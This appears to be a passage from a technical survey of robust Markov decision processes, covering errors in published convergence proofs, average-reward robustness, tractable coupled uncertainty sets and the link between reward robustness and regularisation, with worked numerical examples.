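Kitamura and colleagues trace the error in Wang, Ho and Petrik's proof to a chain of inequalities that requires a negative number to be at least as large as a positive one. An earlier paper by Kitamura and others (2025) made a different mistake by treating the smallest slope of any single worst model as equal to the smallest average of those slopes. Slopes of $-1$ and $1$ average to 0 even though neither is 0, and descent gets stuck in this way when two worst models have opposite slopes.

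The proof by Li and colleagues contains a similar step, which infers from a small average slope that some single worst model has a small slope. Their claim that the combined algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds therefore has no valid proof. Kumar and colleagues claimed convergence in about $1/\varepsilon^8$ rounds by citing Wang, Ho and Petrik, so that claim also lacks a valid proof. The results about evaluating a fixed policy, including the Langevin and Frank–Wolfe theorems and the formula of Kumar and colleagues, are unaffected because they don't involve changing the policy.

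The measured costs in the machine-replacement test are also still valid. Both negative results use finite sets, whereas that test used convex ellipsoids, so they do not show that descent fails there. But they do mean that a planner can't assume the policy where descent stops is the best one.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that descent does converge if every state has a positive starting probability and at least one of two conditions holds for every policy:

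- Only one transition model is worst for the policy.
- Among the worst models, there is one under which every action in every state costs at least as much as it does under the others.

The first condition covers problems in which only the costs are uncertain. A planner can also enforce it for a convex coupled set by adding a large enough penalty on the squared distance between the adversary's model and the nominal one, though this changes the problem being solved. The second condition covers sa-rectangular sets. The resulting bound on the number of steps is polynomial but very large, since it contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ when $\gamma=0.9$.

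Neither condition covers s-rectangular sets in general. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between two fords, and only one is passable. The two models, one for each ford being passable, are then equally bad, and the better ford differs between them. Descent still works in this example, because the worst-case cost rises steadily as the coin is biased either way. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that descent works for all s-rectangular sets. Dynamic programming solves these problems, so this open question matters mainly for problems so large that planners prefer gradient methods.

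### Long-run average reward

The difficulty changes when the objective is average reward per step over an unlimited future. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies this case with a fixed but unknown model and policies that may use memory. Its main result is that a policy has the best possible worst-case average reward if its expected regret per step goes to zero under every model in the uncertainty set. Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with earning the true model's best long-run average at every step.

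Let $\alpha_P$ be the best average reward for an agent that knows the model is $P$. No policy can average more than $\alpha_P$ under $P$, so no policy can guarantee more than the lowest $\alpha_P$ in the set. A policy whose regret per step goes to zero under every $P$ in the set averages $\alpha_P$ under each, so it achieves this bound. The proof does not use rectangularity. In the three-state example with only $p=0$ and $p=1$, an agent that learns which action works averages 0.5 per step, as much as one that knew from the start, while an agent that tosses a coin at every choice averages 0.25.

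The agent can use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without finding the worst model, but calculating the guaranteed average in advance still requires minimising $\alpha_P$ over the whole set.

Learning has to be possible, however. In an example from Wang and Si, the agent's first action puts it permanently in a state with a reward of 1 per step or in one with a reward of 0. Which action leads to which state depends on which of two models is true. An agent that knew the model would average 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 1/2 without that knowledge. To exclude such cases, Wang and Si assume that under every model the agent can travel between any two states, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under any stationary policy. Under this assumption, the regret of existing algorithms grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the regret per step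 approaches zero.

A long-run average is also unaffected by any finite period, so an agent could act badly for a million steps without changing it. Wang and Si therefore measure the transient value, the total reward earned above or below the guaranteed average over time. For ordinary learning algorithms, the shortfall can keep growing because they never stop exploring.

In their alternative, the agent first follows the best policy for the worst-case model while testing whether the observed transitions fit that model. If the test rejects the model, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage, then starts again with a longer stage and a stricter standard for rejection. The agent rarely needs to explore if the worst-case model is true. If the true model allows a higher average reward, the extra reward offsets the reward lost to exploration. The total shortfall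 therefore stays below a constant, however long the agent runs.

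## Which restricted forms of coupling remain tractable?

Dynamic programming fails on a coupled uncertainty set because a state's value does not include what the adversary has chosen in other states. For some forms of coupling, a short record of those choices is enough, and the planner can add it to the state. Other forms need no record because the coupling never prevents the adversary from choosing the worst case in every state. Problems with those sets are easy to solve, but the agent gets no better guarantee than it would with a rectangular set.

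### A cap on the number of faults

In the model that Mannor and colleagues call "lightning does not strike twice", each state has a nominal block of rows and a set of other possible blocks, and at most $D$ states may differ from their nominal blocks. Setting $D=0$ leaves only the nominal model, and setting $D$ to the number of states makes the set s-rectangular again. The model suits faults that are rare and unrelated.

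To choose $D$, they assume that states go wrong independently. If $m$ is the expected number of faulty states, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual number is no larger than

$$m+\tfrac13\ln(1/\delta)\Big(1+\sqrt{1+18m/\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

For ten crossings that each have a 10% chance of being bad, this gives 4.6 at 95% confidence, so a cap of four is enough. An exact binomial calculation gives three. For 100 such crossings the cap is 18, a much smaller share of the total. A storm that can flood every crossing at once breaks the independence assumption, and the cap is then too low.

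The model has two versions. In the fixed version, the adversary chooses the faulty states before the run starts. Mannor and colleagues prove that planning is then NP-hard, even if each state's uncertain parameters lie on a line segment. If only the rewards are uncertain, planning takes polynomial time. In the adaptive version, the adversary decides at each step whether to use one of its $D$ deviations, and the agent finds out afterwards whether it did.

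The adaptive adversary is stronger, because it sees which state the agent has reached before it uses a deviation. The adaptive version is nevertheless much easier to solve, because the number of deviations left, $d$, is all the record that the planner needs. Let $q_t(s,a,d;P)$ be the expected reward at step $t$ under the rows $P$, plus the expected value of the next state when $d$ deviations remain. Working backwards from the last step, the planner computes

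$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\Big\{q_t(s,a,d;\hat P),\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}q_t(s,a,d-1;P)\Big\},$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal model. The adversary either behaves normally and keeps its budget or deviates and loses one unit. When $d=0$, only the first option remains.

Suppose the robot receives a payoff of 1 for crossing both channels, 0.6 for stopping after the first, and 0.35 for staying on the bank. Each crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 normally and 0.5 if it is bad, and at most one crossing can be bad.

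1. At the second channel with the deviation already used, crossing succeeds with probability 0.9, so the robot crosses.
2. At the second channel with the deviation still available, crossing could be as bad as 0.5, so the robot stops and takes the 0.6.
3. At the first channel, the adversary can deviate at once, for a value of $0.5\times0.9=0.45$, or wait, for $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. It deviates at once, and the trip is worth 0.45.

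The robot sets out, planning to continue after a bad first crossing and stop after a good one. This plan makes sense only if the cap holds. With the rectangular set, the trip would be worth only $0.5\times0.6=0.30$, and the robot would stay on the bank.

The running time grows in proportion to $D$. The method also works with an unlimited horizon. Mannor and colleagues extend it to partial deviations, where a shift halfway to the edge of a state's set uses half a unit of the budget. They solve that version approximately by rounding the remaining budget to a grid.

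The adaptive version was tested on a simulated shop that can hold 20 items, buys them at 5 each, sells them at 50, and pays for storage and unmet demand. On a normal day the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, but on some days there is a rush and 20 arrive. The test simulated 100,000 runs of 100 days, with three different rush probabilities. When the cap was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as the optimal policy for a planner who knew about the rushes. Caps of 0 and 100 did worse. These results support a moderate cap, but a planner who can predict the number of rushes that well could also include them in the nominal model and plan as usual.

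The shop can usually recognise a rush, because normal demand reaches 20 on only about one day in 290. In many problems the agent has no such signal. A robot that has just crossed a channel, for example, knows that it succeeded but not whether its chance of success was 0.9 or 0.5. Grand-Clément points out that assuming such a signal is a large departure from the usual robust model, in which the agent sees only states and actions.

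The adaptive budget also counts steps instead of states. A permanent fault in one state uses one unit of the budget at every visit, so a small budget doesn't protect against it. The fixed version does, but it is NP-hard to solve.

### Tracking what the past has ruled out

Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised the adaptive model in 2016 with k-rectangular sets. In Grand-Clément's account, the agent visits each state at most once over a finite horizon, and after each step it sees the whole block of rows the adversary used. These blocks rule out some models, leaving a smaller set of possibilities for the states ahead. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states, the choices made elsewhere can leave at most $k$ different sets of possibilities.

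An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because choices in other states don't rule anything out. A cap of $D$ deviations gives $k=D+1$, because only the number already used matters. In the river example, suppose the first channel's share of the water, $t$, can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. All three values are possible at the second channel before the first crossing, but only one is possible afterwards. This gives four possible sets (one with all three values and three with a single value), so $k=4$. If $t$ can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible sets, so no finite $k$ is large enough.

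The planner adds to the state a label for the remaining set, then uses ordinary robust dynamic programming. The label multiplies the number of states by at most $k$. In the three-level river, the second channel is worth 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the label. The first channel is worth the lowest of $0.9\times0.5$, $0.7\times0.7$ and $0.5\times0.9$, which is 0.45. Dynamic programming without the label gave 0.25.

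The label keeps the adversary consistent along each path, but not across other paths the agent might have taken. For the robot that must cross only the channel where it randomly starts, the guarantee is therefore still 0.5 rather than 0.7. Such sets capture errors that cannot follow one another but miss errors that cancel out on average.

Unions, intersections and products of k-rectangular sets are also k-rectangular, but possibly with a larger $k$, which can be a problem. If the planner lists ten scenarios, each with its own rectangular set, any nonempty combination of them may remain possible after a given history, so $k$ can be as high as 1,023. Grand-Clément adds that nobody has a clear way to extend the model to an infinite horizon, where states recur. The agent must also observe the adversary's probabilities, which is even more demanding than noticing that a deviation has happened.

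### A few uncertain factors behind every transition

A different kind of coupling arises when many transitions have the same causes. A patient's genetics, for instance, affect how the illness develops from every state of health. Goyal and Grand-Clement model this by writing each row as a mixture of $r$ factors, each of which is a probability distribution over next states:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w^i,\qquad w^i\in\mathcal{W}^i.$$

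The planner knows the mixing weights $u^i_{sa}$ but not the factors. The adversary chooses each factor $w^i$ from a separate set $\mathcal{W}^i$, and its choice for one factor doesn't restrict its choices for the others. Such a set is called r-rectangular, or "factor set" for short here.

Robust value iteration needs only a small change:

1. For each factor, find the distribution in $\mathcal{W}^i$ with the lowest expected next-state value, and call that value $\beta_i$.
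2. In each state, choose the action that maximises $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_i u^i_{sa}\beta_i$.
3. Repeat with the new values until they settle.

Suppose one factor describes recovery and has $\beta_1=8$, while another describes decline and has $\beta_2=3$. These values apply to every dose in every state. In one state, a low dose gives a reward of 1 and weights the factors equally. A high dose gives a reward of 0.5 and puts a weight of 0.8 on recovery and 0.2 on decline. With $\gamma=0.9$, the low dose is worth $1+0.9\times5.5=5.95$ and the high dose is worth $0.5+0.9\times7=6.8$, so the doctor prescribes the high dose.

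Each round requires $r$ minimisations, and the total running time is polynomial. Some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, whereas s-rectangular sets may require the agent to randomise.

To explain why the method works, Grand-Clément adds an intermediate state to every transition. From a state-action pair, the process first moves to factor $i$ with the known probability $u^i_{sa}$, then to the next state with the uncertain probabilities $w^i$. In this enlarged problem, every uncertain row belongs to a different state, so the set is sa-rectangular provided that the factors vary independently. Without that condition, any uncertainty set could be written as a factor model with one factor per state-action pair, and planning would be as hard as for coupled sets in general.

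### Are factor sets less conservative?

Goyal and Grand-Clément introduced these sets as "significantly less conservative" than rectangular ones. A later theorem by Grand-Clément and colleagues contradicts this when rewards do not depend on the next state, which is the case the algorithm handles. In that case, a closed factor set has the same worst-case return as its sa-rectangular extension for every stationary policy. As in the earlier example of two states that share one row, the worst version of a factor for given state values is the same for every state-action pair, so one model in the factor set contains all the worst rows.

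The best guaranteed return is also the same, even if the agent may use memory. The river's coupling does matter, because factor sets exclude that kind of coupling. Changing the share $t$ raises the probability of success at one channel and lowers it at the other, whereas a factor set fixes the mixing weights and lets only the factors vary.

Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments seem to support their claim, but the experiments compare the factor set with a separately built s-rectangular set. One test models a machine with eight states of wear and two repair states. The other models a patient with five health states, a death state and three possible drug doses. Goyal and Grand-Clement fitted 12 factors to the machine's nominal model and eight to the patient's. They limited the error in any single probability to $\tau$, which was 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09. The results below are for $\tau = 0.09$, scaled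 so that the ordinary plan earns 100 under the nominal model.

| Result at $\tau=0.09$ | Machine, factor set | Machine, s-rectangular set | Patient, factor set | Patient, s-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case of the ordinary plan | 90.04 | 85.46 | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Worst case of the robust plan | 90.04 | 86.62 | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Robust plan under the nominal model | 100.00 | 97.81 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
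| Robust plan, average over 10,000 random models | 97.55 | 95.79 | 73.77 | 64.94 |

Each column gives the worst case within its own set, and these sets differ in size as well as structure. In the patient test, the factor set limits the total error in a row to $\sqrt6\,\tau$, or about $2.4\tau$. Under the s-rectangular set, the three doses in a state share a total error of at most $\sqrt{18}\,\tau$, or about $4.2\tau$. If the doctor always prescribes the same dose in a state, the adversary can put all $4.2\tau$ on that dose's row, which helps to explain why the ordinary plan does worse under the s-rectangular set. But the factor set can allow errors of $2.4\tau$ in all three rows at once, a total of $7.3\tau$, so neither set contains the other.

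In the second row of the table, the best guarantee for the patient is higher under the s-rectangular set (38.69) than under the factor set (36.56), and the same is true at the two smaller error limits. This confirms that the factor set does not lie inside the s-rectangular one, because if it did, its best guarantee would be at least as high. So by the measure that robust planning optimises, the factor set was the more conservative of the two in this test.

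In both tests, plans for the factor set did better on average over random models, but this average measures typical performance, which robust planning does not optimise. In the machine test, the robust plan for the factor set was identical to the ordinary plan in every run. That test therefore compared an ordinary plan, which ignores uncertainty, with one made for the s-rectangular set, and the ordinary plan did better on random errors.

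Comparing the factor set with its own extension would isolate the effect of the coupling. The rewards in both tests depend only on the state and the action, so the guarantees are equal by the theorem, and no experiment is needed.

Factors can still help a planner by pooling data. Suppose there are ten states and two actions, all 20 state-action pairs share one unknown row, and the data contain 100 observations of each pair. If the planner estimates each row separately, the total-variation balls have the radius of 0.51 computed earlier. Pooling all 2,000 observations into one estimate reduces the radius to 0.10. The guarantee is then much better, but the planner can get the whole improvement from a rectangular set in which every row has the smaller ball.

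### When the reward depends on the next state

The equivalence can fail if the reward depends on where the agent lands. The adversary may then want high probability on some next state in one place and low probability on it in another, and a shared factor can't do both. The earlier example of an agent that bets on whether it will stay or move shows this with a single factor.

Coupling can then raise the guarantee, but evaluating even one policy becomes NP-hard with a single factor. Grand-Clément's proof, which OpenAI's ChatGPT found, uses the clique problem. Each state is a person in a group where some people know each other. The agent has only one action, and the next person is drawn at random from the same unknown distribution $p$ in every state. The reward is 0 if the current and next person know each other and 1 otherwise, including when they are the same person.

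The adversary wants successive people to know each other. It does best by spreading $p$ evenly over the largest clique, a subgroup in which everyone knows everyone else. If that clique has $\omega$ members, the same person comes up twice in a row with probability $1/\omega$, so the expected reward per step is $1/\omega$. Motzkin and Straus proved that no other distribution gives a lower value. With a discount factor of 1/2 and a first step that pays nothing, the worst-case return is exactly $1/\omega$. Computing it therefore gives the size of the largest clique, which is NP-hard to find.

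The rectangular extension is easy to evaluate here, but it lets the adversary move from each person to someone they know, so the guarantee is 0 whenever everyone knows at least one other person. If the largest clique has four people, the true worst case is 0.25.

The algorithm needs factors that vary independently, which rules out a common way to remove next-state rewards. That method records the previous state as part of the current one, so that the reward depends only on the enlarged state. Transitions from different people then lead to different enlarged states, so they no longer share a row and become separate factors with linked probabilities.

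### Mixed sets

Grand-Clément and colleagues also combine the two structures in (s+r)-rectangular sets, where some states have separate blocks of rows, as in an s-rectangular set, and the others share factors. A planner can use such a set when only some states have a common cause. In their example, one state has two actions whose success probabilities are linked, so the agent has to randomise there, and two other states depend on the same unknown number. This set is (s+r)-rectangular, but it is neither s-rectangular nor a factor set.

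A larger family, the generalised rectangular sets, also lets the mixing weights vary. The adversary chooses the weights separately for each state and the factors separately from one another. For given state values, it can pick the worst version of every factor and then the worst weights in each state, so a single model again contains all the worst choices. Dynamic programming therefore works when rewards do not depend on the next state. The result is the same as for the s-rectangular extension, so these sets do not reduce caution either.

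The generalised sets may not be convex, because weights and factors multiply each other, so a policy with memory might do better than the best stationary one.

Limits on the adversary can also apply across factors. Grand-Clément and colleagues discuss an existing low-rank model that has such limits on both its factors and its weights. The model falls outside the generalised family because neither the factors nor the weights vary independently, so the researchers' results don't show that dynamic programming is correct for it.

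### Separate components and shared parameters

In a factored model, the state consists of several components, such as a robot's position and battery level, each with its own transition rows. These components are different from the factors above. The probability of a joint next state is the product of the component probabilities. The same position row applies at every battery level, which is a form of coupling.

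The main advantage is again statistical. Suppose there are ten positions, ten battery levels and two actions, and the data contain 1,000 observations of each joint state-action pair. If we estimate the joint rows directly, each has 100 possible next states and a radius of 0.39 by Petrik and Russell's formula. If each component depends only on its own current value and the action, each component row has 10,000 observations and a radius of 0.05. The error in a product is at most the sum of the errors in its factors, so the joint row is within about 0.10 of its estimate. This estimate is wrong if the components interact, for example if cold weather both slows the robot and drains its battery.

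But planning becomes harder, because the adversary's objective multiplies the uncertain rows of different components, so the minimisation at each state is no longer linear. For sets described by linear inequalities, a worst choice can be found by taking one corner from each component's set, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. If the planner also solves each joint state separately, it no longer requires the same position row to apply at every battery level, which can lower the guarantee.

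Models with shared parameters describe many transitions as functions of a few unknown numbers, such as $t$ in the river example. The simplest relaxation gives every state its own copy of each parameter, which produces a larger, rectangular uncertainty set.

For a fixed policy, a planner can tighten this relaxation by splitting the parameter's range into pieces. It evaluates the policy on each piece with separate copies of the parameter, then takes the lowest result. In the river with a continuous $t$, one piece gives a value of 0.25 for crossing both channels, two give 0.35, and four give 0.40. With $n$ equal pieces the result is $0.45-0.2/n$, which approaches the true worst case of 0.45. Three or more pieces are enough to prove that crossing is better than staying on the bank, which gives 0.35.

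The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of parameters. Splitting each of ten parameters into four pieces gives more than a million combinations. With splitting, finding the best policy is also harder than evaluating a given one, because the best policy may differ between pieces, but an agent that doesn't know the parameters must use the same policy for all of them.

| Form | Error it allows | Error it excludes | Cost of solving |
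|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on faulty states | Any $D$ states wrong for the whole run | More than $D$ faulty states | NP-hard; polynomial if only rewards are uncertain |
| Adaptive cap on deviations | Any $D$ steps wrong, chosen during the run | A lasting fault that the agent meets more than $D$ times | Running time proportional to $D$; the agent must notice deviations |
| k-rectangular set | Any rows consistent with one model along the path | Combinations that the earlier rows rule out | Up to $k$ times as many states; the agent must see the rows used |
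| Factor set | Independent errors in a few shared factors | Wrong mixing weights and links between factors | $r$ minimisations per round; NP-hard if rewards depend on the next state |
| Mixed s- and r-rectangular set | Separate errors in some states, shared factors in the others | Links between the two groups of states | Same as for its s-rectangular extension, if rewards do not depend on the next state |
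| Factored model | Separate errors in each component | Unmodelled interactions between components | Non-linear minimisation that can grow exponentially with the number of components |
| Shared parameters, split into pieces | Different parameter values at different states, within one piece | Values from different pieces in the same model | One rectangular evaluation per piece for a fixed policy; pieces grow exponentially with the number of parameters |

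## How does uncertainty about rewards differ from uncertainty about dynamics?

Coupled sets of transition models are hard to plan against because an error at one state changes how often the agent reaches the others. An error in the reward doesn't change how often the agent reaches each state, so a planner that knows the dynamics can handle many coupled sets of reward functions efficiently without assuming rectangularity.

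### The same visits under every reward

When the dynamics are fixed, each policy has a single occupancy measure $\mu$, so its return, $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, is linear in the reward. Doubling the error at one state-action pair doubles its effect, and errors at different pairs simply add up. (If the reward depends on the next state, the planner first averages it over the known transition probabilities, and the return is still linear.)

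Finding the worst reward function for a given policy then means minimising a linear function over the uncertainty set. This is easy when the set is a finite list, a ball or a region defined by linear inequalities, regardless of how it links the rewards in different states. Finding the worst transition model for a given policy can be NP-hard.

Planning is easier too, because the planner can choose $\mu$ directly. A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state $s'$,

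$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a),$$

where $p_0$ is the starting distribution. The left side measures how often the agent is in $s'$, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. These equations are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope.

The occupancy measures of policies with memory satisfy the same equations. If such a policy has occupancy measure $\mu$, a stationary policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$ has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return under every reward function. Grand-Clément uses this result to prove that some stationary policy is optimal for any closed and bounded set of rewards, convex or not. The argument fails for uncertain dynamics because a stationary policy that matches the original policy's occupancy measure under one model may not match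 it under another.

If the set is also convex, strong duality holds by a standard minimax theorem, because the return is linear in $\mu$ for a fixed reward and linear in the reward for a fixed $\mu$. The proof for uncertain dynamics needed rectangularity.

Dynamic programming still fails on coupled rewards. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that the robust Bellman operator again gives the value for the s-rectangular extension rather than the original set. The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. The insurance example, in which a gamble gives its highest reward when the other state gives its lowest, also works if the unknown number $p$ affects only the rewards.

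### A linear programme for a list of rewards

Suppose the uncertainty set is a list of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$. The planner can find the best guarantee $t$ by solving

$$\max_{t,\ \mu\ge 0}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\le\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,K,$$

together with the equations for $\mu$ above. This is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. With ten states, two actions and 100 candidate rewards, it has 21 variables and 110 constraints, not counting the requirement that $\mu$ be non-negative. For a list of transition models, even approximating the best stationary policy is NP-hard.

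For example, suppose a delivery robot's designer doesn't know whether customers care more about speed or careful handling. The fast policy earns 1.0 if speed matters and 0.2 if care matters. The careful policy earns 0.3 and 0.8, and a compromise policy earns 0.5 either way. Mixing the occupancy measures of the fast and careful policies, with a weight of 5/13 on the fast one, earns 0.57 under both rewards. The robot can achieve this by choosing between the two policies with a biased coin toss at the start, or by following the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure as the mixture.

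Grand-Clément extends the method to other sets. If linear inequalities describe the set, duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, and the problem becomes another linear programme. If finitely many convex constraints describe it, the problem usually becomes a convex programme. For a general closed, bounded and convex set, the planner can alternate between improving $\mu$ and improving the adversary's reward, as long as the planner can optimise over the set.

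### What three structures make the agent do

The effect of structure on behaviour is easier to see with reward sets than with transition sets, because the worst case often has a simple formula. Let $d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s,a)$ be the normalised occupancy, which sums to 1. Returns in this section's examples are also multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1. Let $\hat r$ be the nominal reward.

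**Separate intervals.** If each reward can be wrong by up to $\alpha_{sa}$, independently of the others, the set is sa-rectangular. The adversary lowers every reward as far as it can, and the worst-case return is

$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a)-\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\alpha_{sa}.$$

The planner can subtract $\alpha_{sa}$ from each nominal reward and then plan as usual. If all the widths equal $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha$ for every policy, because $d$ adds up to 1. The guarantee falls, but the agent behaves as it would without robust planning. Unequal widths steer the agent away from state-action pairs with more uncertain rewards.

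**A ball in each state.** Now suppose the errors for the actions in state $s$ form a vector of length at most $\alpha_s$, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. This set is s-rectangular, and the penalty is

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\alpha_s\,\|\pi_s\|_2,$$

where $d(s)$ is the normalised occupancy of the state and $\pi_s$ lists its action probabilities. The length of $\pi_s$ is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt{A}$ if it chooses evenly among $A$ actions. The agent therefore gains by randomising within a state.

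**One ball over the whole reward function.** In a coupled ball, the errors $e(s,a)$ at all pairs together have length at most $\alpha$. The adversary wants to minimise $\sum d(s,a)\,e(s,a)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can be no lower than $-\alpha\|d\|_2$, and the adversary reaches that value by choosing

$$e(s,a)=-\alpha\,\frac{d(s,a)}{\|d\|_2}.$$

The penalty is thus $\alpha\|d\|_2$. The adversary lowers the reward most where the agent visits most often, so the agent gains by spreading its visits across states as well as actions.

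Suppose $\alpha=0.4$. One policy has a nominal value of 1.0 and always stays on the same state-action pair, so $\|d\|_2=1$ and its worst case is $1.0-0.4=0.6$. Another has a nominal value of 0.9 and spreads its visits evenly over four pairs, so $\|d\|_2=\sqrt{4\times 0.25^2}=0.5$ and its worst case is $0.9-0.2=0.7$. The robust planner chooses the second policy. If each pair's reward could instead vary independently by up to $\alpha$, the worst cases would be 0.6 and 0.5, and the planner would choose the first.

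With a ball in each state, the result depends on where the four pairs are:

| Set with radius 0.4 | Policy on one pair, nominally 1.0 | Policy on four states with one action each, nominally 0.9 | Policy on one state with four actions, nominally 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A ball in each state | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| One ball over all pairs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

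The first two sets are the sa-rectangular and s-rectangular extensions of the third. Robust value iteration on the coupled ball would therefore produce the numbers in the middle row, including an incorrect value of 0.5 for the policy that visits four states.

Gadot and colleagues also work out the penalty for other ways of measuring the total error. If the absolute errors must add up to at most 0.4, the adversary puts all of the error on the most visited pair, and the worst cases are 0.6 and 0.8. If only the largest error is limited, the set is again the box of equal intervals. A single limit on the whole reward function therefore doesn't guarantee a coupled set.

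### Is spreading out really safer?

If the reward errors at different pairs are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then the error in the return has standard deviation $\sigma\|d\|_2$. The penalty $\alpha\|d\|_2$ is proportional to this standard deviation. An agent can reduce both by spreading its visits across pairs, much as an investor reduces risk by buying several stocks.

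This advantage disappears if the errors have a common cause. Suppose one faulty sensor makes the rewards at all four pairs look 0.4 higher than they are. The second policy is then worth only 0.5. The ball excludes this case because the combined error has length 0.8, twice the radius. A planner who suspects such faults needs a different set, even if no single error exceeds 0.4.

The plain ball also ignores how well the planner knows each reward. Gadot and colleagues extend their results to weighted norms, which can correct this. If the weights are the numbers of observations $n(s,a)$, the penalty becomes proportional to

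$$\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{n(s,a)}}.$$

If the first policy's pair has 100 observations and each of the others has four, this is 0.1 for the first policy and 0.25 for the second, so the policy that spreads its visits is now riskier.

The coupled ball's guarantee also requires the reward function to stay fixed over time. Gadot and colleagues write that a robust agent can deal with rewards that vary arbitrarily over time within the set, but this is true only of rectangular sets, not of the coupled ball. If the second policy takes one action in each of four states, an adversary that sees the current state and picks a new reward function at every step can always use its full budget of 0.4 on the current state-action pair. Each reward function lies in the ball, but the return is 0.5 instead of the guaranteed 0.7.

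### Regularisation as robustness

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use regularisation, which subtracts a penalty from the return to keep the policy from becoming too extreme. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that planning against an s-rectangular set of rewards is the same as planning with a penalty on the action probabilities in each state. For example, the ball in each state gives the penalty $\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_2$.

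The penalty can make it better to randomise between actions than to always take the one with the higher nominal reward. Suppose a state has two actions with nominal rewards 1.0 and 0.9, the radius is 0.4, and the episode ends after the choice. Always taking the first action guarantees a reward of 0.6. The best policy takes it about 59% of the time and guarantees 0.67. Always taking the first action becomes optimal only if its nominal reward exceeds the second's by at least 0.4, the radius.

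The entropy bonus, a popular regulariser, adds $-\sum_a\pi_s(a)\ln\pi_s(a)$ to the reward and so favours randomised policies. Derman and colleagues obtain it from an uncertainty set in which the reward for each action rises by at least $\ln(1/\pi_s(a))$. The adversary picks the smallest increase for each action, and the average of these increases under the policy is the entropy. However, this set depends on the agent's policy, whereas in ordinary robust planning the planner fixes the set beforehand.

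A fixed uncertainty set gives the same entropy bonus if it links the rewards of the actions within a state. For two actions, one such set allows any reward changes $\delta_1,\delta_2$ for which $e^{-\delta_1}+e^{-\delta_2}\le 2$. The worst case differs from the entropy bonus only by $\ln 2$, which is the same for every policy. The adversary can lower one action's reward by nearly 0.69, but only by raising the other's a lot. So the entropy bonus protects against overrating one action while underrating the other. It doesn't protect against overrating both by a large amount, but that error gives the agent no reason to prefer either action.

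Shifting Derman and colleagues' intervals by $\ln b(a)$, where $b$ is a given action distribution, turns the bonus into a Kullback–Leibler penalty that keeps the policy close to $b$.

All these penalties depend on action probabilities one state at a time. The penalty for the coupled ball, $\alpha\|d\|_2$, depends on visits across the whole problem, and Gadot and colleagues call it frequency regularisation. Kitamura and colleagues describe a wider equivalence. With known dynamics, maximising any concave function of the occupancy measure is the same as planning for the worst case over some set of rewards, provided the function is finite on and around the possible occupancy measures. The equivalence holds because a concave function is the minimum of its tangent planes, and each tangent plane is a reward function plus a constant that the planner can build into the rewards. It covers some methods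 for exploring an environment and for imitating a demonstrator, as well as planning with a list of rewards.

### Computing and testing the coupled penalty

For a fixed policy, the planner computes the occupancy measure, subtracts the adversary's errors from the nominal rewards, and evaluates the policy as usual. Improving the policy is less direct, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits other states, and so changes the adversary's errors at every state-action pair, which value iteration cannot account for.

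Gadot and colleagues use gradient ascent on the policy instead. They prove that the gap to the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps, if every state has a positive starting probability. The counterexample in which gradient descent gets stuck between two transition models doesn't apply here, because only the rewards are uncertain.

Gadot and colleagues first tested their method on random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. They trained one policy against the coupled ball and another against a separate ball of the same radius in each state. They then drew 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution around the nominal one, with correlated errors. For each policy, they averaged the worst 5% of returns. The policy trained against the coupled ball had the higher average, and its results depended less on the radius.

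This test favours the coupled ball. Under normally distributed rewards, the average of a policy's worst 5% of returns is its nominal return minus 2.06 standard deviations, and the standard deviation depends on the agent's visits in much the same way as the penalty does. Giving both sets the same radius also favours the coupled ball when that radius is large, because 15 separate balls together allow a total error 3.9 times as large. The coupled ball's better results are evidence for using it when reward errors resemble random noise, but little evidence about systematic errors.

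Their other tests used two simulated control tasks, driving a car out of a valley and making a four-legged robot walk. During training, the agent was penalised for small accelerations in the first task and for staying near the centre line in the second. At test time, the researchers changed the range of accelerations or positions that incurred the penalty. They compared their method, the frequency penalty, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and with domain randomisation, which trains on many variations of the reward. They ran each method ten times. When the range differed greatly from the one used in training, the frequency penalty gave the highest returns in both tasks, even though domain randomisation had seen altered rewards during training.

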